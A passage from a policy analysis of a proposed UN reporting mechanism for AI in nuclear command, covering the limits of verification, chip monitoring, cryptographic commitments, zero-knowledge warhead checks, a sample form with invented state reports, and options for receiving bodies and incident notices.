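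Delayed release suits incidents best. The state could tell the public about the satellite launch after correcting the model, much as the senators did in 1980. A fixed delay of, say, five years would be simple to administer but often the wrong length, because some command equipment stays in service for decades while a model may change several times in a year. It would make more sense to delay publication until the state had replaced the faulty version and checked that the new one did not repeat the mistake. Only the state would know when that was, so it could postpone publication indefinitely. It could reduce suspicion of this by lodging a sealed account at once, perhaps with a cryptographic commitment that would expose later changes to the text.

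The last option is to report in aggregate instead of describing the incident. The state could report that between one and five errors reached a duty officer that year, and that officers corrected all of them before anyone raised an alert. This is reassuring and gives an attacker very little information. A range works better than an exact number, because a count that rises from 14 to 15 reveals a single event.

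Aggregate figures conceal more about states with large nuclear forces than about states with small ones. The United States has so many command systems that reporting "AI supports between ten and twenty functions" would not identify any of them. Pakistan has a much smaller nuclear force, so a category might contain only one system, and reporting on that category would reveal as much as naming the system. A common form could let states merge categories until each contained several systems, though the smallest forces might be left with only one category, "nuclear command".

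## Whether a report on AI can be checked

A state could answer every question on a UN form, protect its secrets, and still write something untrue, so other governments would want to know which of its statements they could test. The statement they are most likely to read is that a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons, since most nuclear-armed states have already said something like it, but this claim is also one of the hardest to check.

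### Why missiles are easier to check

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has relied on physical measurements, which trained experts can compare with an objective standard, and that AI has no equivalent. New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile because they could inspect it in person. Objects that look alike usually differ in some way that an instrument can detect. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the outwardly identical SS-25. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons, because the missiles carried different warheads.

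Physical evidence can also contradict a report long after the event. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and the mix of radioactive elements in them showed that the work had gone on over a longer period. Software leaves no such physical evidence, and a warning centre that uses a deep-learning classifier looks the same in satellite images as one that uses an older rule-based program.

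An on-site inspection would reveal less about AI than it does about weapons at a missile base, because operators can change software once the inspectors leave. They could load an old program before the visit and restore the new one that evening, or keep copies on machines that the inspectors never see. An inspector would have to search every computer in the network to confirm a state's report that it has no AI in its launch communications.

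Even an inspector with all the code could not tell whether a human really decides. A technical expert in the exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran pointed out that staff can treat the same algorithm's output as an idea to check or as a confirmed finding. Which they do depends on their orders, their habits and how much time they have. Officers may also be able to reject the output but know that doing so would hurt their chances of promotion.

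The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) sets three minimum conditions for a real human step. Decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. An outsider might learn something about the first two conditions from screens and training manuals. The third concerns a future crisis, and a government that had sincerely followed its own rules for decades could still abandon them when a war began.

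### What outsiders could look at

The table lists the main ways to look for evidence. None would prove that a human decides, but each could support or undermine a narrower claim.

| Method | Access the state must give | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with budgets, purchases and doctrine | None beyond what is already public | The report does not contradict the public record |
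| Evidence of training and exercises | Manuals, drill records or places for observers | Officers practise questioning and stopping the software |
| Demonstration on a non-operational system | A room, a console and invented data | The designers built a human step that can work |
| Outside review of procedures | Secret documents and interviews with staff | Rules exist and staff appear to follow them |
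| Monitoring of computing hardware | Sensors on chips or data links | Whether chips are training models or doing other work |

Whatever the UN decides, rivals and researchers will compare a report with public documents. For example, the Pentagon's published strategy for joint command (JADC2) relies on AI to organise incoming information for commanders. According to Fujimoto and Benz, one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into it. If the United States reported that its nuclear command system had no connection with AI-based command software, readers could cite the strategy and ask whether that plan had changed.

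Reports from Russia and China could be checked in a similar way, but against weaker material. ORF reproduces Saltini's comparison of how sources in the three countries describe AI in nuclear command. The Russian sources describe AI as already supporting day-to-day activities and as useful for planning retaliation, while the Chinese ones stress better early warning. A Russian report that mentioned only cybersecurity would look incomplete beside the Russian sources. But many of the sources in the comparison show interest in AI, not a purchase, so a state could truthfully say that it had decided against using it.

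Comparing a state's report with its other publications puts the most open states at a disadvantage. Critics can search American budgets, audits and congressional testimony for contradictions, while North Korea publishes almost nothing that could contradict its report. A reader who only counted contradictions would wrongly trust North Korea more than the United States.

Training records are better evidence of whether officers have any real control. The most informative would come from drills in which instructors feed false warnings into the software and record how often officers reject them. Officers who reject 45 out of 50 are clearly doing more than approving what appears on the screen, while officers who reject only two provide little real check on the software. A state could keep the results secret but report that it runs such drills and what happens when an officer fails one.

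Foreign observers at an exercise would see the procedure, although the host would presumably choose its best crew and an easy scenario. The European Leadership Network proposes a smaller step, voluntary notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. Its model is the Vienna Document, under which states in Europe and beyond announce major military activities in advance. Notice prevents misunderstanding, but other governments would learn little from it about what the officers did.

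In a demonstration, visitors could sit at a copy of a warning console running on invented data. They could see whether the screen marks AI-generated assessments, whether an officer can call up the original sensor readings, and what the system does when someone overrules it. This would show that the designers had thought about the human's role, and other states might copy a good design, but it would not show that the real command post uses the same software. To check that, inspectors would have to examine the operational machine. If they relied on that machine's own report of its software, its owner could program it to give the expected answer.

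Reviewers with security clearances could check more by reading the test reports, interviewing officers separately and comparing their accounts with the written rules. Foreign governments would still have to trust the reviewers. A rival may doubt a national auditor's findings, but the state under review is unlikely to give the rival's own expert access. An ally with its own access to secrets could be a compromise, although it has an interest in a favourable verdict.

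There are also limits on what any reviewer can find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI whose top level includes short-notice visits and continuous monitoring to detect active deception. The researchers who proposed the scheme call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". An AI expert in the project by Wehsener and colleagues thought tools for verifying AI would always fall short. That expert wanted permanent teams to keep attacking the systems, because nobody could permanently certify a system as safe.

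### Research on monitoring chips

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns computing hardware, on the reasoning that a state can hide a program more easily than a building full of specialised chips that uses as much electricity as a town. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors have to confirm both that a state uses its declared chips as it says and that it has no large undeclared collection elsewhere.

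Researchers have described six largely independent layers of evidence that could be used to check a report on AI. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could start using these last three fairly soon, but much of the hardware does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

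Researchers are developing technical ways to check how AI hardware is used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world instead of individual chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A statistical model fitted to these recordings detected all 188 episodes in which the operator hid training among permitted tasks, usually within a few seconds.

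The result depended on the operator recording the baseline honestly. When Kimpson's simulated operator ran some training during that recording, the monitor could miss later training. An adversary would try this. The experiment also tested only one chip and did not include an operator who adapted his evasion methods to the monitor.

Small models are a more basic problem for checking reports on AI in nuclear command. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military purposes, such as classifying infrared signals. A laboratory might train a classifier for those signals on a few chips in an ordinary office, and activity on that scale could fall within the margin of error of sensors designed for large data centres.

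Even if chip monitoring worked perfectly, a foreign government could use it to learn that a warning centre was running a model, but not whether an officer could overrule the output. Monitoring might be more useful to a state that wanted to show it had not connected its command system to a very large commercial model, because such a model needs much more hardware.

Giving inspectors the access they need to check a report would be a serious obstacle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for continuous on-site monitoring of large chip clusters and requires owners to switch off any cluster that inspectors cannot be sure is free of banned work. That may be tolerable for a commercial data centre, but a state that switched off its missile-warning computers would be unable to detect an attack.

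*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains why more sensors may not make agreement easier. The measurements that show whether a state is complying can also reveal how quickly it can mobilise its computers and where its weak points are. If the state restricts the data for that reason, uncertainty remains and its rival's politicians demand more access. Better analysis makes this worse in one respect, because the tools that detect violations can also extract more secrets from harmless-looking data. The paper is about limits on large training runs, but the problem would be more severe in a nuclear command post, where response times are among the secrets.

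### How a cryptographic commitment works

A state that cannot let anyone check its account today could at least use a cryptographic commitment to ensure that it cannot alter the account later without detection. This is roughly the digital equivalent of leaving a sealed envelope with a notary.

The basic tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string. Changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string or to find two documents that share one. A state could use it as follows:

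1. Officials write the document. For example: "Software helps to sort infrared data. It has no part in composing launch orders. An officer has at least two minutes to reject its output."
2. They generate a long random number and attach it to the document.
3. They run both through the hash function and publish the result, which might be 64 characters long.
4. Years later, they give the document and the random number to a chosen reader.
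5. The reader runs both through the same function. If the result matches the published string, the document is the one the state wrote at the start.

The random number prevents a rival from guessing the document's contents. A form with ten yes-or-no questions, for example, can be completed in only 1,024 ways. Without the random number, a rival could hash all of them in less than a second and see which one matched.

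*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) develops this idea for North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, and North Korea feared that the list would give American forces targets to bomb. Under the proposed scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole list at once and reveal it one site at a time. An earlier paper, *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017), considers early commitments for warhead inventories, which most states are reluctant to declare.

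The scheme uses a structure called a Merkle tree, which lets a state reveal one item without the others. For example, a report might have four entries: early warning, decision support, communications and guidance. The state hashes each entry with its own random number, hashes the results together in pairs, and then hashes the two resulting hashes together. It publishes only the last hash. To reveal the entry on early warning, it hands over that text and its random number, the hash of the entry on decision support, and the combined hash of the other two. The reader can recompute the published hash from these and learns nothing about what the other three entries say.

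In the North Korean version, the researchers divide the country into a grid of 151,200 points, with an entry for each. Nearly all the entries would record no site, since outsiders expect only 100 to 200. If American intelligence suspected a site in a particular valley, North Korea could open the entry for it and prove whether it had declared one there. A report on AI could similarly use a standard list of functions, with an entry for each whether or not the state used AI for it, so that the number of entries would not reveal how many functions used AI.

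Philippe, Glaser and Felten add two refinements that would suit a yearly report. If the document includes a random number supplied by an outsider, the state cannot have prepared the commitment before it received that number. If each year's signed commitment contains a hash of the previous one, the state cannot replace any earlier answer without detection. The system would also need a single public register, because a state that could lodge several commitments for the same year might later open whichever one it preferred.

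Hash functions can become insecure over time. Researchers have produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, a once-standard function. Philippe, Glaser and Felten suggest combining several functions, so that the commitment stays secure as long as one of them does. Each side could then choose a function it trusts.

The commitment does not show that the document is true, because a government that lied in its first report could still use it to prove that the report had not changed. In the North Korean scheme, inspectors check the list by visiting each site after North Korea reveals it. Inspectors could not make a comparable visit to check AI in a command post, so most of the entries would remain unconfirmed even after a state opened them.

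A commitment could still help an honest state. Suppose news of a false alarm leaks in 2030, and the state says its officers had two minutes to reject the software's output. Rivals might suspect that it invented the rule after the leak. The state could open its 2027 entry to show that it had already described the rule. A state without such an entry could refuse to open anything, but other governments would notice the refusal.

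### Comparing secret objects without seeing them

Nuclear scientists have worked on the harder problem of showing that a statement about a secret object is true without revealing the secret. An inspector wants to know that an object in a container is a real warhead, but the owner cannot let the inspector learn how it is built. Older proposals use an "information barrier", a device that measures the object and shows only a green or red light. The inspector has to trust that nobody rigged the electronics, and the owner has to trust that they do not leak secret information.

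Glaser, Barak and Goldston's 2014 proposal, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, avoids measuring the secret. Their *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* had explained the principle with marbles two years earlier. Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that they hold equal numbers without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but Bob cannot tell what it was because he never knew how many marbles were already in those buckets.

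For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The owner preloads a set of detectors with the reverse of the image a genuine warhead would produce. When neutrons pass through a genuine warhead onto these detectors, the two patterns cancel and every detector shows the same total, apart from random noise. A fake leaves a visible pattern. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of this method with cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. The test confirmed that matching arrangements were identical without revealing the pattern, and detected arrangements that differed significantly.

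An owner might still try to cheat. Suppose there are ten objects, one of them a genuine warhead that the inspector trusts and the other nine fakes, and the owner prepares nine detector sets to match the fakes. The inspector assigns the sets at random. There is a one-in-ten chance that the genuine warhead gets the one genuine set, in which case everything appears to match. Otherwise at least one object gets the wrong set, and if the instruments miss a mismatch one time in ten, the cheat succeeds with probability:

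0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

If a second round was independent of the first, it would reduce this to about 0.04.

The protocol needs a trusted warhead for comparison. The inspector could choose one from a deployed missile, on the reasonable assumption that a state does not keep fakes on its missiles. Human control has no obvious equivalent. Inspectors could in principle confirm that the software in a command post is identical to a reference copy, but somebody would first have to establish that the reference copy leaves a human in control. The exercise by Wehsener and colleagues showed that human control depends on people as well as software.

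Zero-knowledge methods might prove some narrower claims. Participants in that exercise suggested "zero-knowledge reviews" of algorithms, and cryptographers have developed proofs that a hidden image-recognition model produced a given output. A state could commit to its classifier and then prove that it correctly handles an agreed set of simulated events, perhaps including the kind of sunlight on clouds that caused the Soviet system's false alarm in 1983. Other governments would learn that the state has a classifier that passes the test, but they would still have to trust its claim that the command post uses that classifier.

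### How much a report should change minds

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference checking would make. Suppose an outside government thinks there is a 0.8 probability that a certain state keeps humans in control of its nuclear weapons. The state will report that it does so with probability 0.9 if this is true, and with probability 0.7 if it is false, since a false report carries little risk and looks good. The state files the report, and nobody can check it.

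It helps to imagine 1,000 such states. In 800 of them humans are in control, and 720 of these file. In the other 200 they are not, and 140 of these file anyway. Of the 860 reports, 720 are true:

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.72 / 0.86 ≈ 0.84

The outside government should raise its estimate only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.84, because dishonest states are almost as likely to file a report as honest ones.

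Now suppose that checks catch or deter most false reports, so that only 0.2 of the states without human control manage to file one and have it accepted. Honest states are unaffected. The 140 false reports fall to 40, and the estimate rises much further:

0.72 / (0.72 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.76 ≈ 0.95

The checks would have to stop five of every seven false reports to achieve this. The methods available now would probably stop a much smaller share of false claims about human control. If comparing reports with budgets and manuals stopped only one false report in seven, the estimate would be about 0.86, hardly better than with no checks.

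A report's effect also depends on how confident the reader already is. A suspicious rival who starts at 0.3 would move to 0.36 after an unchecked report and to 0.66 after a well-checked one. An ally who starts at 0.95 would change little after either. Reports are most useful to governments that are unsure, and many of the states that voted for resolution 80/23 may fit that description better than the nuclear rivals do.

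In this example, silence is more informative than an unchecked report. Of the 1,000 states, 80 with human control and 60 without it file nothing, so the estimated probability that a silent state has human control falls to 0.57. But this assumes that honest states nearly always file. Russia and the United States both object to the UN process for other reasons, and if honest states often refuse on principle, a missing report is much weaker evidence about whether a state has human control.

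No calculation can settle whether 0.95 is high enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept rather than on a seismological calculation. They did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

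Starting in the 1970s, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent about two decades testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions, and the 1996 test-ban treaty adopted many of its ideas. Daley suggests joint technical trials for AI on a much shorter schedule. For nuclear command, scientists from rival states could begin by using a mock-up to test whether an observer can distinguish a crew that makes its own decisions from one that approves whatever the software recommends. If experts cannot do this with a mock-up, there is little point in negotiating access to a real command system.

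### What unverified reports are good for

Supporters of reporting can reply that a report may be useful even if nobody can check it, partly because it creates a record. North Korea's 1992 declaration was damaging because it was specific. If North Korea had said only that it managed its plutonium responsibly, the samples would not have contradicted it. Similarly, a report stating that every officer has two minutes to reject a warning gives an auditor, a journalist or a defector a definite claim to compare with the facts.

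A report may matter most to people inside the system, because it gives them a public claim to check against what they know. An engineer who knows that officers have only ten seconds to decide can expose a false claim only if the government has said they have longer. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but think their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Nuclear command staff are few, carefully selected and bound by severe secrecy laws, so disclosures will probably be rare.

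The other argument is that preparing a report forces a government to examine its own systems. Some evidence from other fields supports this, including Guthrie's observation about returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), by the political scientists Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons, found that repeated reporting and review under human rights treaties went together with improvements in practice. This was partly because governments learned from the process and became better at collecting information.

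Evidence that reporting improves governments' human rights practices is only indirect support for a UN report on nuclear AI. Under the human rights treaties, committees of independent experts question each government in public and campaign groups submit their own evidence, but a government that posts a page about its nuclear software faces neither. The improvement may come more from the questioning than from writing the report, and governments that report diligently may already have been inclined to improve. No published study appears to have tested whether reporting on nuclear forces leads a government to review its command systems.

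The United States has held fail-safe reviews by its own decision, without any international report. The European Leadership Network wants nuclear-armed states to repeat such reviews as AI changes their systems. Each review would check whether someone could corrupt the data, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. A state can do this without admitting a foreign inspector. If a UN form had a field for the date of the last review, a defence ministry that had never held one would have to say so, leave the field blank or give a false date.

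An unverified report could do harm if readers mistook it for proof. A parliament might stop asking questions about command software because the government had already "reported to the UN", or an ally might accept an assurance that it would otherwise have tested. The rise from 0.80 to 0.84 in the invented figures suggests that such a report deserves some weight, but not enough to justify ending the questions.

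## A reporting mechanism worked through: the form, the receiving body and the follow-up

A reporting mechanism for AI in nuclear command would have to get states to make specific statements and give other governments a regular chance to question those statements. No government has proposed the illustrative mechanism below as a whole, but nearly all of its parts come from proposals or from reporting systems that states already use.

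In 2013 a UN group of experts on outer space devised a test for measures of this kind, which Puscas reproduces in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for UNIDIR. The designers of a measure should be able to say who will carry it out, what they will do, why, when and how, and how others could confirm that they did it. Resolution 80/23 makes the "why" clear but doesn't specify the "when" or "how".

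The Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters found similar gaps in the wider discussion of military AI. In its interim report (A/81/257, published in July 2026), the Board named three practical problems: whether measures should address safety risks, security risks or both; which actors they should cover; and which outcomes they should prevent. The measure in this illustration addresses safety risks, covers any state with a part in nuclear command or warning, and aims to prevent a launch by mistake or without authority.

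The Board also distinguished building trust, which often takes long political effort, from building confidence, which can work between governments that distrust each other. A yearly form can only build confidence. A retired Indian ambassador chairs the Board, and its members include specialists from Beijing, Moscow and Washington. They do not speak for their governments, but their interest in voluntary declarations suggests that the idea has some support beyond the resolution's sponsors.

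### Six questions

The form would fit on two pages:

1. What is your policy on human control of nuclear weapons? Does it cover the information behind a decision and the execution of an order? What do you mean by "AI" and "control"?
2. Which uses of AI do your rules forbid in nuclear command and the systems connected to it?
3. Do you use AI for each of the seven functions listed? Answer "used", "not used", "withheld" or "no role".
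4. Who tests an AI model before operators may use it, who approves it, and how do operators practise overruling it?
5. What has changed since your last report?
6. Whom should other governments contact with questions, and whom in an emergency?

The seven functions are detecting launches, merging and assessing warnings, proposing options to leaders, composing and sending orders, protecting networks, guiding delivery vehicles, and running conventional systems that share data or equipment with nuclear command.

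Question 1 follows paragraph 2 of resolution 80/23, and the split between information and execution comes from the 2022 statement by France, Britain and the United States. The request for definitions comes from cyber diplomacy. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had no agreed terminology, so they invited each government to submit a list of its own terms with explanations, as Puscas records. Asking for definitions would partly answer Russia's objection about the lack of agreed ones.

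Question 2 combines the 2024 American framework's prohibitions on certain uses with the ban on autonomous nuclear weapons that the SIPRI researchers proposed. This question may be hard to keep in the form, since Puscas finds that states have promoted limits on their own behaviour less often in global talks than in bilateral or regional ones.

Question 3 has a fixed list of categories, like the UN arms register, and a "withheld" answer adapted from the Arms Trade Treaty form. The seventh function is included because Pakistan complained that resolution 80/23 missed dangers outside NC3. Question 4 is modelled on the published American and British review procedures. The Board also included common testing standards among the measures that states could develop for military AI.

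Question 5 is based on the biological weapons forms, on which a government can declare that it has nothing new to report. Question 6 comes from the UN cyber directory, in which states name separate diplomatic and technical contacts.

The form would need to define "AI" and "used". By default, "AI" would mean software trained on data, which excludes rule-based programs. AI would count as "used" if anyone on duty, or any operational system, received its output. Without this second definition, a state could keep a classifier on trial for years, on a screen beside the official one, and truthfully answer "not used".

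### Two invented reports

Arvenia is an imaginary state with about 150 nuclear warheads. Its ally Tolmark has none but hosts a radar that sends Arvenia warning data. Their reports might read as follows.

| Question | Arvenia | Tolmark |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Only the President can order nuclear use. People can monitor, correct and stop every AI model that informs the order or helps to carry it out. | Tolmark has no nuclear weapons and no say in their use. Its officers can correct or stop any AI model at the radar. |
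| Uses ruled out | No AI model may compose or send a launch order, or raise the alert level of nuclear forces. | No AI model may delete a radar track before an officer has seen it. |
| Detecting launches | Used | Used |
| Merging and assessing warnings | Used | No role |
| Proposing options | Withheld | No role |
| Composing and sending orders | Not used | No role |
| Protecting networks | Used | Withheld |
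| Guiding delivery vehicles | Withheld | No role |
| Shared conventional systems | Used | Used |
| Review and testing | Engineers from outside the development team test each version. A deputy minister approves it. Crews practise rejecting false warnings. | Arvenia tests the software. Tolmark's air force repeats some of the tests. |
| Changes | Last year's answer for merging and assessing warnings was "not used". | None |
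| Contact | Foreign ministry for questions; defence ministry duty desk, day and night, for emergencies | Foreign ministry |

A diplomat from Malta would learn from Arvenia's two pages that its promise covers more than the President's decision, and that software trained on data now helps to judge whether a warning is real. Since Arvenia uses AI both to detect launches and to assess warnings, she would naturally ask whether one model handles data from both the satellites and the radar. She would not learn how accurate the software is or how long an officer has to reject its output.

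A rival would learn that Arvenia installed its assessment software within the past year. Arvenia could have hidden this only by answering "withheld" from the start, as it may have done for options.

Both reports cover the radar, so outsiders can compare them, much as they compare buyers' and sellers' reports in the arms register, though the check is weaker. If Tolmark had answered "not used" for detecting launches, one of the governments might be hiding something, or the model might run in Arvenia after the data arrived. Officials from the two governments would probably compare drafts beforehand, so contradictions would be rare. Tolmark's report might matter most at home, where its parliament could ask why the air force repeats only some of the tests.

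An ally that hosts nuclear weapons would find the form harder to complete. Researchers believe several European countries store American nuclear bombs, but NATO governments neither confirm nor deny where the bombs are. Such a country could report its public membership of a nuclear alliance without mentioning what its air bases hold. It might also refuse to report on principle, as American allies did when China and Russia wanted them to report under the NPT. Using one form for all states would avoid the separate category those allies objected to, although they might still suspect that the form was meant to single them out.

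For each question, the table gives its value to other governments, the risk to the state that answers it, and the evidence that might support or contradict the answer.

| Question | What others could learn | What it could reveal | How they could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | How far "control" extends | Almost nothing | Comparison with doctrine and earlier statements |
| Uses ruled out | A definite limit | Little, if the wording is general | Contracts, auditors, people inside the system |
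| Functions | Where to direct further questions | Where to direct spies, especially in a small force | Budgets, purchases and allies' reports |
| Review and testing | Whether anyone independent tests the software | Little, without names or dates | Manuals, observed drills and demonstrations |
| Changes | Whether last year's answers still hold | Roughly when new software arrived | Comparison with earlier reports |
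| Contact | Whom to call | Nothing important | A test call |

Question 4 would probably yield the most information for the least risk, and question 3 would cause the most argument. Besides letting small nuclear forces merge functions, sponsors could let any government leave question 3 blank in its first two reports. A state that answered only the other five questions would still have published more about its procedures than most nuclear-armed states have.

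### Where to send the form

There are five plausible arrangements for receiving reports. In the last, the P5 would write a joint report and then pass it to the UN.

| Recipient | Members | How it decides | Nuclear-armed members | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, with UNODA | 193 | Majority vote | All nine | Votes every year; short of money |
| NPT review process | About 190 | Consensus | Five | Three review conferences in a row without an agreed outcome |
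| Conference on Disarmament | 65 | Consensus | All nine | No treaty since the test ban of 1996 |
| Security Council | 15 | Nine votes and no veto | Five permanently, Pakistan until the end of 2026 | Permanent members split over AI |
| Joint P5 report | Five | All must agree | Five | No joint statement on AI in nuclear command |

The NPT is the treaty most closely connected to the subject, and its five nuclear-weapon States already write national reports. But India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside its review process, so a form used only there would not cover India or Pakistan, the two countries involved in the Nur Khan strike. India would also be unlikely to agree to report through the NPT. In October 2026 it told the First Committee that disarmament needs a universal and non-discriminatory framework, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls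 and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Conference on Disarmament, and Pakistan wants to discuss AI there. However, any of the 65 members can block a decision, including one about what to discuss. El Salvador, Kiribati and Malta, half of the original sponsors of resolution 80/23, are not members and could attend only as observers.

In the Security Council, the states with the most to report could veto any reporting requirement. They also disagree about whether international bodies should have a role in AI. At a Council meeting in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation, according to the Russian technology outlet CNews (*Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026).

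The P5 might find a joint report easiest to accept, because they would control every word. Judging by their common framework for NPT reports, a joint text on AI would probably contain only what the most reluctant member would accept. It would be more useful if each government answered the six questions separately and the five then sent their answers to UNODA together.

The General Assembly is the best recipient, mainly because all nine states are members and none of them can veto its decisions. Choosing it also fits the Board's view that the UN should help to develop measures on military AI within a "universal, inclusive framework", while smaller groups continue their own work. However, the Assembly can only request reports, not require them. Because stand-alone measures tend to lose participants, the five NPT nuclear-weapon States could also attach the completed form to their national NPT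 reports and send UNODA a copy.

Addressing the request to "any State with a part in nuclear command or warning" would avoid the dispute over who counts as a nuclear-weapon State. It would not help with Israel, which has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons and so could hardly describe how it commands them. North Korea might submit a report to gain recognition as a nuclear-weapon State. UNODA could publish that report with a note that publication implies nothing about a country's legal status.

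### Publication, questions and a yearly summary

UNODA could send out the form each January, remind governments in April and set the deadline for 31 May, when reports to the arms register are also due. It would publish every report in July, with a translation beside the original. The Board thinks digital tools for translation and analysis could help states with fewer specialists take part.

Publishing the reports in one official place would also give some protection against forgeries. The Board warned that disinformation can distort a state's intentions and wants confidence-building arrangements to address this explicitly. If a forged Arvenian report described a machine that could launch missiles by itself, a foreign ministry could check it against UNODA's copy within minutes.

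A fixed date also makes a missing report noticeable. The UNIDIR experts Puscas consulted observed that voluntary measures create an expectation of compliance, and that states face stern political reactions when they abandon a long-standing practice. Such reactions do not always work. Criticism has not led China to resume its yearly plutonium declarations, for example. But a government would find it harder to stop reporting after ten years than after one.

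The procedure for questions comes from the proposal that failed with the rest of the NPT conference's final document in May 2026. Governments would send written questions to UNODA by the end of August. UNODA would forward them and publish each one with the reply, or with a note that the state had declined to answer. The First Committee could set aside half a day for discussion in October. If some states would speak only in private, the discussion could exclude the press and campaign groups, as long as the written answers stayed public.

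The wording of a question would greatly affect whether Arvenia could answer it safely. If Malta asked whether one model handled both satellite and radar data, Arvenia could safely answer "no". But a truthful "yes" would show an attacker where one corrupted model could defeat two sensors, and declining to answer would suggest the same thing. Malta could instead ask whether Arvenia's rules require its two warning systems to use separate models. A "no" would still be embarrassing, but it would describe a policy without revealing how engineers had built the system. It might also prompt Arvenia to adopt such a rule.

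Each year, UNODA would write a summary of a few pages listing which states had reported, which answers had changed, how often each state had answered "withheld", and which questions had gone unanswered. Before publication, UNODA could ask a government about an obvious contradiction, such as reporting a use that it says it prohibits, but it would not judge whether a report was true.

UNIDIR could add a longer comparison of the reports. According to A/81/257, the institute's trustees were satisfied that it had kept the trust of all five permanent members of the Security Council, which few other organisations could claim on this subject. Funding would be difficult, because UNIDIR depends mostly on voluntary contributions and the UN has cut its small share of the institute's budget by 20 per cent for 2026. A nuclear-armed government that disliked the comparison could also stop contributing.

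The Board recommends periodic reviews of existing measures. To keep the form from becoming outdated, as the biological weapons forms have, the Assembly could make the list of functions expire, perhaps four years after adoption, so that governments would have to renew or revise it.

### Separate notice of serious incidents

A yearly report would be too slow for a false alarm. Suppose Arvenia's new assessment software mistakes pieces of a falling rocket stage for twelve warheads. Officers reject the warning after three minutes because it doesn't match the radar data, but by then Arvenia's bomber crews have started their engines. A neighbouring nuclear power may notice the bombers without knowing about the mistake.

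Arvenia's duty desk should call the neighbour at once, through a military hotline or a centre like those that handle American and Russian launch notices. The message could be as short as "false alarm, no attack under way, aircraft standing down". The UN would have no part in this call, because UNODA is an administrative office, not a crisis centre. Months later, after engineers had replaced the faulty version and tested the new one, Arvenia would send UNODA a short notice describing the kind of error, how people had caught it, and whether the repair was complete.

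The 2013 outer space experts provide a precedent. According to Puscas, they recommended notices of high-risk re-entries, such as a large piece of debris falling out of control. UN experts on cybersecurity have suggested that governments share their methods for classifying incidents by scale and seriousness, which would help with the threshold here. A state could be required to give notice whenever an AI error leads it to change the readiness of its forces or to alert its national leader. It could report smaller errors once a year as a range.

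The neighbour might suspect that the call was a trick to cover a real attack. Regular test calls would help, because officers on both sides would know the procedure and perhaps each other's voices. States in the UN cyber talks recommended table-top exercises for their contact directory, and nuclear rivals could also practise with an invented false alarm. States would probably still make the urgent call more often than they sent the later notice to UNODA, because the call protects them from attack while the notice mainly benefits everyone else.

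### From a request for views to an agreed form

The route through the General Assembly has seven steps:

1. A group of states drafts a resolution that asks the Secretary-General to collect views on a reporting form. The First Committee and then the full Assembly vote on it. One state cannot block it.
2. The Assembly's budget committee approves any extra money. By long custom it tries to decide by consensus, so one large contributor could delay the funds.
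3. UNODA writes to governments and publishes their replies. A state can stay silent but cannot stop others from answering.
4. The Assembly sets up a small panel to draft the form. If the panel needs consensus, one member could block the draft.
5. A few volunteer governments try out the draft. Any of them could withdraw, but others could continue.
6. The Assembly adopts the form by majority vote. One state cannot block it.
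7. Governments file their reports. Each nuclear-armed state can refuse to file its own.

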